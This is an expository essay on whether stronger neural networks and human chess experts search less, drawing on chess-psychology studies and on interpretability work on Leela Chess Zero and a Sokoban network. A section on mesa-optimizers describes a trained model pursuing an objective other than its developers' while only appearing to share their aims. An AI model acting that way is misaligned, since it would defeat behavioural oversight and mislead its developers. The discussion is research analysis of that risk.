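# Does greater competence mean less visible search in learned systems?

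## The question and the terms it needs

In psychology and artificial intelligence, search means generating several possible moves or plans, evaluating where each one leads, and selecting the best. Traditional chess programs do this, and so do people who weigh their options one by one. It is harder to tell whether a neural network does, because it learns its method during training, from examples or trial and error, and its developers usually don't know what that method is. Some networks may search internally, while others may rely on heuristics, which are learned rules that give an answer from the present state without examining future ones. AI safety researchers would like to be able to tell the two apart, and one worry is that this will get harder as networks get better.

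The worry comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses this position as its running example. White is to move. The black king is in the corner on h8, the white queen covers the escape square g8, and a white rook is on d4. The only winning move is knight to g6, which looks like a blunder because a pawn can take the knight. That capture is Black's only legal reply, and it opens the file in front of the king, so the rook can move to h4 and give checkmate.

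A novice who meets this position will probably try moves one at a time. Knight to g6 loses a knight, so the novice may look at half a dozen other moves before returning to it, or may never return. A master has seen the combination of cornered king, covered escape square and waiting rook many times, and on the usual account sees the mate almost at once. People often trace that account to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had chess players think aloud. The master finds the better move and seems to do less work to find it.

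Carried over to neural networks, the thought becomes an argument:

1. Experts search less than novices, because they recognize more.
2. Training makes networks more expert.
3. So stronger networks will show less search.
4. So researchers whose tools look for search will find less of it in the models that matter most.

Studies of human players test the claim about experts. Training does make networks better at their tasks; the doubtful part of premise 2 is whether they improve as the master supposedly did, by storing patterns that make search unnecessary. Theory about what training favors and comparisons of the same network with and without an attached search program both bear on this. Testing whether stronger networks show less search requires following a network as it improves, or comparing weaker and stronger ones. Studying a single strong network can show at most that strength and look-ahead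 are compatible. The conclusion about tools depends on how well the tools work and, for language models that reason in writing, on how much of their reasoning they write down.

One step can also be false while another is true. Even if masters turned out to search more than novices, stronger networks might still search less, for reasons unrelated to human memory.

### Three ways for search to become less visible

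Visible search is search that an observer can detect in a system's written reasoning, behavior or internal activity. If an observer finds less of it in a stronger system, there are at least three possible explanations.

The system may do less searching. That is the master who recognizes the mate and plays it.

Alternatively, the system may search as much as before but in a form that is harder to read. A strong player might consider whole threats rather than single moves, and a network might search over patterns of activity that match no concept researchers thought to look for. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) expect that the more a network compresses its internal representations, the more they will look like noise.

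Or the search may move into the system's internal activity. A language model that used to write out three approaches before choosing one might come to compare them internally and write down only the one it chooses. Search can also move from use to training. This is called amortization, which means doing a lot of computation during learning so that producing an answer later takes little.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, offer an unusually clean case. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a conventional search engine, spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and used up about 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained networks to predict the scores. The largest reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster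 level, with no search program attached. (An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, calculated from results against rated opponents.)

How much of the search moved is less clear than that rating suggests. In a tournament among the engines, the network scored 2299 and the version of Stockfish used to train it scored 2711. A network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero, scored 2292 when it picked moves alone and 2858 when it guided a tree search of 400 simulations per move. Search during play was therefore still worth several hundred points. Also, "no explicit search" means only that no search ran outside the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that such a network may have learned to look ahead, or even to search, internally.

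If a tool detects little search in a network, the meaning of that result depends on which of these has happened. If the network searches less, the result is correct. If the network searches in a form the tool can't detect, the result is a false negative. If the search has moved into training, the result is correct for the running network, but the network's choices still reflect that earlier search.

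### Looking inside a network

A policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each available move. A forward pass is one run of an input through a network's layers. The number of layers and the amount of computation are fixed, so the network cannot use more computation on a harder position.

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine that normally pairs this network with an external tree search. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the network is trained to match its move probabilities to the share of visits that the search gave each move. The network is therefore already partly an amortized search. Jenner and colleagues studied it without the external search. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and still plays above 2600 on Lichess with one forward pass per move. Any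 lookahead it does must happen within those 15 layers.

Each layer of the network produces a large set of numbers called activations. Leela has a separate set for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can examine what the network stores at a single square, such as h4.

Researchers can test whether Leela encodes the rook's later move by training a probe, a simple model that reads a given piece of information from the activations. They collect thousands of puzzles in which they know the later move and train the probe to predict it from the activations alone. The probe might work out the move itself, so Jenner and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. That probe found the square where the piece would land 15% of the time, compared with 92% for the probe trained on the real network.

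A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. Jenner expressed the same concern in an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*. If he had only the probe to go on, he said, "I would be pretty worried about any actual mechanistic claims".

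Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on the original position and on a corrupted copy that differs in one detail, such as an added piece that spoils the mate. The researcher then runs the original again, but overwrites the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run. If the probability of knight to g6 drops sharply, that square in that layer carried information the network needed. In the example position, the middle layers were sensitive to patching at h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

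A large corruption of the board would disturb everything at once, so Jenner and colleagues looked for small ones that changed Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's.

The two methods can disagree. Patching one place at a time may miss an effect that the network spreads over many places, while a probe may pick up information that plays no part in the decision. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes could read the opponent's moves from the network, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that those moves influenced its choice. A working computation also does not always determine the output. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favored the winning move but its final layers replaced it with a safer one, so someone who saw only the moves would have concluded that the network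 had missed the win.

### Look-ahead, plan representation and search

People use these words loosely, which causes much of the disagreement about whether networks "plan". It helps to treat them as three claims, each stronger than the one before.

Look-ahead means using information about future moves or states to choose the present action, whether or not the system compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead in this sense. They did not test whether the network compares one line of play with another, and they list this as a limitation.

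A plan representation is an internal state that encodes future actions and that, when someone changes it, changes what the system does. The exact version comes from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them back, so one careless push may ruin a level. The definition starts from a plan, which is just a sequence of future actions, *a*ₜ for all times *t* after the present. Let *z*ₜ be the network's internal state now, *s*ₖ a possible state of the puzzle at a later time *k*, and *m* some simple model such as a probe. The network causally represents its plan if two conditions hold:

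- Prediction: *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) on average, so that the simple model can read the later actions from the present state.
- Causality: when a researcher modifies *z*ₜ, the later actions change in the way that *m* predicts.

The causality condition is hard to meet. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often hurt its play, but that random changes did too. Jenner also said the team had no result in which an edit made the network choose a specific different move. There is good evidence that Leela looks ahead, but no evidence yet that it has a plan a researcher can rewrite.

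Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating multiple possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial and the evaluation rough, but the system must represent competing plans and select among them.

A system can meet the first two definitions without meeting the third. In the earlier example of the knight sacrifice, a network might recognize the cornered king and immediately encode one line: knight to g6, pawn takes, rook to h4. The rook move is the reason for the knight move, so if a researcher edited the encoded line to send the rook elsewhere, the network would no longer give up its knight. This network looks ahead and has a plan, but it does not search, because it never produces a second line to compare with the first. The same is true of the master in the usual account, who sees the mate and plays it.

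The third claim is much harder to settle for real networks, because a better analysis can reveal mechanisms that an earlier one missed. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their Sokoban network held a plan for its boxes and that they could redirect the boxes by editing the plan. They found no sign that the network scored several plans and chose between them, and concluded, with "low confidence", that it did not search. The following year, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the same network. They found rival paths for a box that suppress each other until the stronger one wins, and a mechanism that prunes paths running into obstacles.

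The three claims also do not nest perfectly. A network could compare plans in a form that no simple model can decode. It would then be searching but would fail the test for a plan representation.

### Optimizers, and the reason for wanting to detect one

Much of the interest in finding search goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and if the system itself explicitly represents that function. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that fits this description. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta": training is one optimizer, and the model is another one level below it.)

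The definition concerns a system's internal process. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the search that produced it was done by a human designer, and the cap itself runs none. Similarly, a chess network that had amortized all of its search would not meet the definition, however well it played. The definition also requires an explicit objective, which a system can lack even if it searches. For example, a network might compare lines of play using a jumble of chess-specific rules without representing winning as a goal.

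Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about two dangers. A model might carry out powerful optimization that its developers never intended, and take extreme actions as a result. Or it might optimize for something other than what they trained it to do. In an interview with Filan, Hubinger illustrated the second danger with a maze. Developers reward a model for reaching the end of small mazes, and each maze has a green arrow at the end. A model that aims for the end and a model that aims for the arrow behave identically throughout training. If the arrow is then moved to the middle of a larger maze, one model goes to the end and the other goes to the arrow. Developers cannot tell from behavior in training which aim a model has, or whether it is a bundle of heuristics with no aim at all, so the remaining option is to look inside. Barez and colleagues add that safety measures based on behavior,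 such as training on human feedback, are not robust against a model that only acts as though it shared its developers' aims. This makes the argument from chess uncomfortable, because if it is right, inspecting models for search yields less just as they become capable enough to do serious damage.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) say that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, and that its learned values differ from its training reward. The difference is harmless. Training penalized the network 0.1 points for every step, but its learned values do not depend on path length. It is also unclear how much safety would follow from finding no search anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to give a system coherent aims, but conceded in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

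### Less of what?

"Amount of search" can refer to several quantities, and studies of chess players and of networks do not all measure the same one:

- the number of candidate moves, meaning moves available now that the player considers;
- the number of positions the player examines, counting those reached in imagination;
- depth, counted in plies, where a ply is one move by one player (the knight sacrifice ends in mate after three);
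- speed, or positions examined per minute;
- the gain from extra thinking time.

Measures of search can move in opposite directions, so whether a master "searches less" than a novice depends on which one is reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice considers six candidate moves and follows each for two plies, examining twelve positions in a minute. A master considers two candidates and follows each for nine plies, examining eighteen positions in half a minute. The master has considered a third as many candidates but examined 50% more positions, searched more than four times as deep, and examined three times as many positions per minute.

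Most of these are hard to count in networks, because researchers can't ask a network which moves it considered. They can measure the gain from extra time, but only if the network's design allows it. A single forward pass through Leela does not. The Sokoban network is recurrent, meaning that it carries its internal state from one step to the next, so researchers can show it the same picture repeatedly before letting it move. Six such thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. But the benefit did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine on the same levels. A network that keeps improving a single plan would also gain from extra time.

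## What chess players report while choosing a move

The claim that experts search less than novices rests largely on recordings of chess players thinking aloud. A researcher shows a player an unfamiliar position, asks for the best move, and records everything the player says before choosing one. The player must not touch the pieces while thinking. The researcher then turns the transcript into a tree of moves and counts its parts.

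Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, prints one such transcript in full. The player, rated 2001, spends the first two minutes on general judgments, saying that White's isolated pawn is no great problem, that Black's bishop is badly placed, and that White should avoid exchanges and attack the king. The player then considers a first concrete line, in which White's bishop takes the knight on f6, Black's bishop takes back, White's knight goes to e4, and Black's bishop retreats to g7 or e7. The player sees no progress for White there and drops the idea. This line counts as one candidate move, five positions (the two retreats count separately) and a depth of four plies.

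The player restarts the analysis from the current position twelve times in thirteen minutes, then pushes a pawn to b4. The analysis covers eight different candidate moves and 52 positions, with an average depth of about 3.7 plies and a longest line of nine. On Gobet's scale, where 5 is a winning move and 0 a losing one, the pawn push scores 1. The winning move, capturing on d5 with the bishop, is not among the eight candidates.

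Some of this counting takes judgment. The player says that "the first move that comes to my mind" is knight to e4. That move is not among the eight either, because the player names it while still surveying the position and never returns to it as a first move. Players also skip moves, sometimes saying what White threatens two moves from now without saying what Black does in between. In two studies cited in *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006), such gaps made up 10% and 12% of all moves.

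### De Groot compared the best with the very good

Adriaan de Groot gathered much of his data from elite chess players. According to an interview with Gobet in Chess Life (2018), he covered a 1938 tournament in Amsterdam as a journalist, where the eight best players in the world were competing. He persuaded five of them, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, to take part in his experiments. The following year, he collected more data on the steamer that carried many European masters to a team championship in Buenos Aires.

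De Groot's main comparison, published in 1946, was between five grandmasters and five players of the class now called Expert (2000 to 2200 Elo). On the position for which he had the most data, the grandmasters examined 35.0 positions on average and the Experts 30.8. Their longest lines averaged 6.8 and 6.6 plies. The grandmasters considered 4.2 candidate moves and the Experts 3.4. On this evidence, the grandmasters did not consider fewer moves, but they chose much better ones, scoring 4.8 on the five-point scale against 2.6, and took about three minutes less.

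Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, put De Groot's Experts about 600 Elo points above the average rated player. A gap of 400 points already gives the stronger player a 92% chance of winning. De Groot had shown that search looks much the same among very good players. He had a few transcripts from weaker players, but not enough to support a comparison.

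Later writers dropped that restriction. In a 2008 article subtitled *Sixty years of citing de Groot*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet wrote that authors often cite him as having found that experts and novices search alike, when the players they call novices were candidate masters. Careful authors contributed to the error. Gobet himself had summarized the result in 1998 as a lack of difference between "players of various levels of skill", and elsewhere in the same article as one between top players and "amateurs". Both phrases are defensible, but a reader who sees only the summary will picture a beginner.

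The psychologist Dennis Holding raised a separate objection in 1985 that the sample was too small. The data support his objection. The grandmasters' position counts averaged 35, with a standard deviation of 23.8. With that much variation and five players in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of twenty positions.

### Chunks, and the random boards

If grandmasters found better moves without searching more, their advantage had to come from something else, and de Groot found a large difference in memory. When he showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it, the stronger players did far better.

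Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied what a strong player sees in a few seconds. They tested three people, ranging from a master to a novice. In one task, the player copied a position that stayed in view, and the researchers recorded each glance back at it. In the other, the player rebuilt a position after seeing it for five seconds, and the researchers recorded the pauses. The glances and pauses showed where one group of pieces ended and the next began. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other, and that stood in some chess relation such as attack or defense, probably came from memory as a single unit, which Chase and Simon called a chunk. The master's chunks were larger, so the master could hold more of the board in the same small short-term memory.

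They also ran the test with pieces scattered at random, and the masters lost nearly all of their advantage. If masters simply had better memories, they should have kept it. In a later experiment, reported in Campitelli's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise* (2003), a grandmaster and an international master correctly replaced 83% and 85% of the pieces in positions from real games, an Expert 54%, and two people who did not play chess 18% and 14%. On random boards the two masters fell to 22% and 19%, and the Expert to 18%. Pooled results from many studies have since shown a small advantage for strong players even on random boards. This fits the theory, because someone who knows more patterns will find more of them by chance.

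Chase and Simon proposed that a better memory for positions leads to better moves because chunks are stored with information, such as a move that is often good when the pieces are arranged that way, a plan, or a judgment about who is better. Recognizing the pattern then brings the move to mind. An early computer simulation gave an estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 patterns for a master, and a later one gave an estimate of 300,000 or more for a grandmaster.

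This is the source of the idea that a master sees the answer and plays it. The memory experiments established that masters know a great many patterns, but they did not measure search. The claim that those patterns keep the search small came from the theory. Holding doubted that claim, though he accepted that masters know the patterns. He thought strong players were strong largely because they looked further ahead.

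### Forty-eight players and one position

Gobet used transcripts from 1986 to test the two views' differing predictions. If skill depends mainly on search, stronger players should examine more positions and search deeper. If it depends mainly on recognition, they should consider fewer candidate moves, return more often to the same one, jump between candidates less, and need less time to orient themselves. Both views predict that stronger players will choose better moves and choose them faster.

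Gobet tested 51 Swiss men on de Groot's position and excluded three who already knew it. The remaining 48 were split by rating into four groups of twelve, and each player had up to thirty minutes to choose a move. The table below gives the averages, and its last column shows which differences were statistically reliable.

| | Masters (2200–2450) | Experts (2000–2200) | Class A (1800–2000) | Class B (1600–1800) | Reliable difference |
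|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of move (0–5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | Masters above class A and class B |
| Candidate moves | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | Masters below class A |
| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 | None |
| Positions per minute | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | None |
| Mean depth (plies) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | Masters above class B |
| Longest line (plies) | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 | None |
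| Minutes before first line | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | Class B slower than masters and class A |
| Total minutes | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 | None |

Masters considered about half as many candidate moves as class A players. Seven of the twelve masters considered three or fewer, while five of the twelve class A players considered nine to eleven. But the two groups examined almost the same number of positions in total, because the masters examined more positions per candidate.

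In this sample, weaker players did not always consider more moves. Class B players, the weakest group, considered no more candidates than Experts did. They also examined fewer positions, which suggests that they produced less of everything. The only reliable finding is that masters considered fewer candidates than class A players did.

Depth rose more regularly from each group to the next, by about 0.6 plies for every 200 Elo points. The trend across all 48 players was clear, but when Gobet compared the groups in pairs, only the difference between masters and class B players was statistically significant. These results matched Holding's expectation for the average line, but the longest lines did not differ reliably between groups.

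Experts did not differ reliably from any other group on any measure. De Groot had compared Experts with stronger players, at the top of the scale, where differences are hardest to see. Even with twelve players in each band, Gobet would not have found a difference in search if he had tested only masters and Experts.

The predictions about returning to the same move also held up. Masters tended to examine a candidate move and then go straight back to it to look further, while Class A players more often switched to another move before returning. De Groot had called this repeated return "progressive deepening", and thought it helped players make up for the limits of memory and apply what they learned in one line to another.

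The number of positions examined varied widely between individuals, from four for one class A player to 177 for one master. Another class A player searched deepest, to 23 plies, while no master went beyond 14. According to Gobet, this class A player could not judge the positions along the way and so had to keep going until reaching an ending simple enough to understand. A stronger player would have known who was winning and stopped earlier. Very deep search can therefore be a sign of missing knowledge.

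Mean search depth accounted for about 19% of the variation in move quality, and Elo rating for 29%. When Gobet controlled for mean depth, longest line and number of positions, rating still accounted for almost 18%. Something besides the amount of search was helping stronger players. Pattern recognition is the obvious candidate, although the experiment did not measure it directly.

### Depth depends on the player and on the position

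One position is not enough to show how chess players think in general, and this one may have been too easy. By de Groot's analysis, a player with enough knowledge could see that White was winning without looking more than nine plies ahead in any line, so masters had no reason to look further.

Neil Charness used other positions, a ten-minute limit, and players rated from 1284 to 2004. He reported in 1981 that mean search depth rose by about 0.5 plies for every 200 Elo points, close to Gobet's figure for a stronger sample. To reconcile this with de Groot's results, Charness suggested that depth increases with skill up to about Expert level and then stays flat.

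He also followed one Canadian player for nine years, during which the player's rating rose from 1600 to about 2300, from average club strength to international master level. The player's search depth did not shrink, but it did not increase significantly either. At half a ply per 200 points, it should have increased by nearly two plies. The study covers only one person, but its design is the closest to what the argument about neural networks requires, which is a single learner observed at several stages of learning.

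Pertti Saariluoma's 1990 data are the best support in this literature for the idea that the very strongest players search less. He gave players ten minutes for tactical positions, where a forced sequence decides the game. The number of positions they examined and the depth of their search both rose with skill up to a rating of about 2200, then fell. Players at that level examined 52 positions to an average depth of 5.1 moves, while his international master and grandmaster examined 23 positions to an average depth of 3.6 moves.

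Gobet explains this curve by proposing that pattern recognition both aids search and reduces the need for it. Patterns bring moves to mind, so a player who knows more of them can search deeper in the same time. They also help a player judge positions, and a player who can already tell that a position is won need not look beyond it. If players learn the moves first and the judgments later, depth should increase through the middle ranks and decline near the top. This account fits Saariluoma's data well, but it was developed after those data were known, and the top of the curve consists of two people. Gobet's computer model of search predicts that average depth keeps growing with skill, but at a decreasing rate. In small simulated samples, the model produces enough random variation for two very strong players to search less deeply than the masters.

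Harder positions give a very different picture. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players complex problems and found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and more. For strong masters some of the figures were ten times higher than in earlier studies, and they concluded that previous research had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search. Campitelli's thesis from the year before describes what appears to be the same experiment. Four players had up to thirty minutes for each of three positions, and for two of these Campitelli told them that there was a single solution to find. The averages were:

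| | Grandmaster | International master | Expert | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate moves | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Positions examined | 370 | 405 | 153 | 88 |
| The same, without repeats | 182 | 162 | 97 | 59 |
| Positions per minute | 12.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Mean depth (plies) | 10.8 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 2.8 |

The two masters examined more than four times as many positions as the class B player. About half of these were repeats from going over the same lines again, but even not counting repeats, the masters examined nearly three times as many. Campitelli calculates that search depth rose by 2.4 plies for every 200 Elo points, four times Gobet's figure.

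That last number is somewhat doubtful. The thesis's summary gives the grandmaster a mean depth of 13.8 plies, but its figures for the three positions average 10.8, and Campitelli seems to have used the higher number. With the lower one, depth rises by about 2 plies per 200 points between the class B player and the grandmaster. Either way, the estimate comes from only four people, and a technical fault lost the class B player's data for the third position, which drew the deepest search. On that position, the grandmaster's lines averaged 19 plies, with one of 39, and the Expert's averaged 7. On the two positions that all four players completed, the grandmaster averaged 6.7 plies, the international master 7.6, the Expert 7.4 and the class B player 2.8. The grandmaster's greater depth therefore comes from a single position that required deep search. The difference in the number of positions searched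 is more reliable, since it appears every time.

The number of candidate moves also varied less regularly with skill. On the first position, which de Groot had also used, the grandmaster considered thirteen candidates, more than anyone else. On the second, the grandmaster considered four and the class B player fourteen. On the third, the international master considered only one, but examined 456 positions after it.

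Seven years later, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) repeated de Groot's procedure in *Expertise in complex decision making* with 22 players: six grandmasters, five international masters, six Experts and five class A players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in the older studies. Connors and colleagues nevertheless interpreted their results as supporting de Groot's overall conclusions and the view that skill is based on recognition. Campitelli co-wrote both this study and the 2004 one, so the difference in emphasis does not come from rival research groups.

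Campitelli and Gobet propose the most likely way to reconcile Holding's view that skilled players search more with the view of de Groot's followers that they don't. Strong players use recognition when the position is simple or the clock is short, and search extensively when the position is hard and they have time. Each view partly reflected the positions that researchers used.

### The version of the premise that survives

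The argument's first premise was that experts search less than novices because they recognize more. These studies provide little evidence about novices, since most of the "weak" players were competent club players. Among rated players, they support a modest version of the claim about candidate moves, which is that masters usually consider fewer first moves than club players do. There are exceptions, such as the grandmaster who considered thirteen.

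Masters search at least as deep as club players, and usually a little deeper. They also examine at least as many positions, and several times as many on hard problems. Saariluoma's two top players are a real exception because they searched less than masters, but two players solving tactical positions with a ten-minute limit are too little evidence for a general rule that search decreases with expertise.

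If a neural network came to resemble a chess master as it improved, researchers might find it weighing fewer alternatives at the current move, but they should find at least as much information about later moves in the network as before.

### Search that players do not report

All these counts are limited because players can report only the thinking they are aware of. Chassy and Gobet note that nobody can consciously inspect a chunk. A player who recognizes a pattern is aware of the move that comes to mind but not of the process that produced it. They add that even when researchers get grandmasters to talk, it is unclear what the grandmasters leave out. Campitelli, who relied on the method, also points out that the experimenter cannot control which moves a player analyzes or how deeply.

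Stronger players probably leave more out of their reports. Gobet suggests that a master who has stored a whole sequence of moves as one chunk can play through several plies in the mind's eye "without much conscious search". Some of those plies may be missing from the recording. A player who thinks faster than they can talk will also have to leave things out.

This affects the two main findings in opposite ways. If masters fail to mention some of the moves they look ahead to, they search deeper than the transcripts show, so the finding that they search at least as deep as weaker players still holds. The finding about candidates is less secure, because a master who names three moves may have considered only those three, or may have rejected a dozen others too quickly to notice. In the second case, the search still happened, but neither the master nor the researcher could observe it. Gobet's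 masters spoke for about a minute before their first line of moves. By then they had mostly narrowed the legal moves down to three, and the transcripts contain almost nothing about how they did it.

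## Time limits, eye movements and fitted models of human planning

Transcripts leave out whatever players don't say, so some psychologists infer search from what players do. They record which moves people choose, how long they take and where they look, and ask what kind of thinking would produce that record. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, call planning "an internal and inherently unobservable process". They write that the main way to study it is to fit a computational model to people's choices and check how well the model predicts them.

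### A game simple enough to model

Nobody has predicted individual chess players' moves very accurately with such a model. Many laboratory planning tasks, on the other hand, end after two or three choices, which leaves no room for deep planning. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game of intermediate complexity. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

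Their model of a player has two parts. One is a quick evaluation of a position, which counts patterns such as two or three pieces in a line that still has room for four. Leaving aside an adjustment for whose turn it is, the value of a position *s* is

*V*(*s*) = Σ *w*ᵢ [*φ*ᵢ(*s*, own) − *φ*ᵢ(*s*, opponent)]

where *φ*ᵢ measures how much of pattern *i* a player has and *w*ᵢ is the weight this person gives it. The other part is a search that uses the evaluation:

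1. Before each move, the model randomly drops some of the patterns on the board, as a person might overlook them.
2. It tries every legal move, evaluates the resulting positions with some random error, and discards moves that fall too far below the best one. This is pruning.
3. It follows the line in which both sides play their best moves so far, and expands the position at the end of that line in the same way.
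4. It passes the new values back up the line, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Another line may now look better, in which case the search switches to it.
5. After each round it stops with a fixed probability and plays the move with the highest value.

Computer scientists call this best-first search, because it always extends the most promising line. It meets the strict definition of search.

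Fitting a model that searches doesn't by itself show that people search, so van Opheusden and colleagues compared their model with 22 alternatives, including one that evaluates only the positions one move ahead. Models without the deeper search predicted people's choices less well, as did models that never overlooked a pattern. The full model predicted 41% of the moves held out from the fitting. Thirty people who knew the game tried to tell the model's play from human play and were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

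The researchers also tested the model on data that had not been used to fit its parameters. They used the tree of moves it built in each position to predict how long the person would think, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with actual thinking times. They also tracked the eye movements of ten other players. The squares the model visited during its search correlated at 0.54 with the squares the player looked at, partly because of branches that reached as far as seven moves ahead. Neither correlation is especially high, and a player may look at a square only because an important pattern runs through it. Still, a model that predicted the moves correctly for the wrong reasons would have been unlikely to also predict thinking time and gaze.

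### What changed as people learned

Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart, totalling about three and a half hours. For each person and session, the researchers estimated planning depth (the length of the model's best line, counting both sides' moves), the share of patterns missed, and the quality of the evaluation. They could measure quality because a computer can work out the true result of most positions in this game.

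The players gained 90 Elo points between the first session and the last. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer missed patterns, and they estimate that slightly worse evaluation lowered the gain by 6.6. The rest of the gain falls outside these three measures. Planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so the extra depth didn't come from taking longer.

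Peak, a mobile app company, offered the game to its users, and the researchers analyzed 1,000 randomly chosen people who had each played at least 100 games. As in the laboratory, depth rose with experience and players missed fewer patterns. Unlike the laboratory players, the app users also improved their evaluations. They had started with worse evaluations than the laboratory players, who may have had little left to learn about which patterns matter.

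This design is more useful for the argument about neural networks than most of the chess studies, because it follows the same learners as they improve. Charness followed one learner this way, while these two experiments followed 30 and 1,000. On average, the learners came to search more.

### Recognition as a cause of deeper search

A memory test suggests why. Nineteen people who had completed the five sessions and nineteen who had never played saw a position for ten seconds and then rebuilt it. The experienced players were better at rebuilding exactly the patterns the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose that practice sharpens players' perception of these patterns, so they can judge each imagined position faster and look further ahead in the same amount of time.

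If that is right, better recognition seems to have led these players to search more. At least for learners at this stage, that reverses the chess argument that experts search less because they recognize more. The experiment did not manipulate recognition directly, so the causal claim remains a proposal, but it fits the faster play and the deeper lines.

In their commentary *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that the players searched deeper as they improved, and credit the study with contributing to an important debate. Gobet's own theory gives pattern recognition the larger role, but he had partly expected this result because in his model patterns both aid search and cut it short. The commentary also describes the game as "relatively simple", which affects how far the result generalizes. Four-in-a-row needs only a handful of pattern types. Chess has many more, some of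 which players learn only through long experience or teaching, and van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect knowledge of such patterns to account for more of the skill in chess.

The players were also not experts by the standards of chess, where a hundred games would barely make someone a club player. Charness had suggested that search depth rises up to about Expert level and then flattens. These data are not evidence for or against that, because no player came close to the level where depth would flatten.

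The estimates of depth depend on the model too. The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, more than the players reported and more than earlier studies found. Part of the excess arises because the model stops at random, so it often goes on searching after its choice has settled, which people presumably don't do. Letting the model stop early lowered its estimates, but depth still increased with expertise.

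A more serious worry is that the model may lack patterns that players learn. Suppose a player learns to recognize a formation that wins by force in three moves. The player can then choose the right move without looking ahead. A model that doesn't include the formation can fit that choice only with a search three moves deeper, so the fit would show more search even though practice had made that search unnecessary. The researchers got the same result with other versions of the model and have no evidence that extra patterns would change it, but they concede that they can't rule such patterns out. The eye movements give some evidence that people search, but they can't show whether search increases with practice, because the researchers did not track how gaze changed over that time.

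In another experiment, thirty people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned deeper, as expected if the measure of depth is valid, but they did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning.

### Taking away the time to search

Chess researchers have also used time limits to test how much grandmasters rely on recognizing patterns. Recognizing a pattern takes a second or two, while following lines of play takes minutes, so if grandmasters rely mainly on recognition, a short time limit should hardly weaken their play.

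A 1988 study by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall seemed to confirm this. Three masters played about as well in blitz games as in slow ones, while three class B players got worse. But the study measured move quality with subjective ratings, which in the slow games failed to distinguish the masters from players they would beat almost every time. The ratings could easily have missed a decline in the masters' blitz play.

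Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined Garry Kasparov's results when, as world champion, he played four to eight strong opponents at once. He had little time for each board, yet he performed at a rating of 2646, against his usual 2750. They called this only slightly lower and credited recognition. The 104-point drop is small compared with the gap between Kasparov and a club player, but a player would be expected to score about 64% against an opponent rated that much lower. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, cite a calculation that the drop would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about sixtieth.

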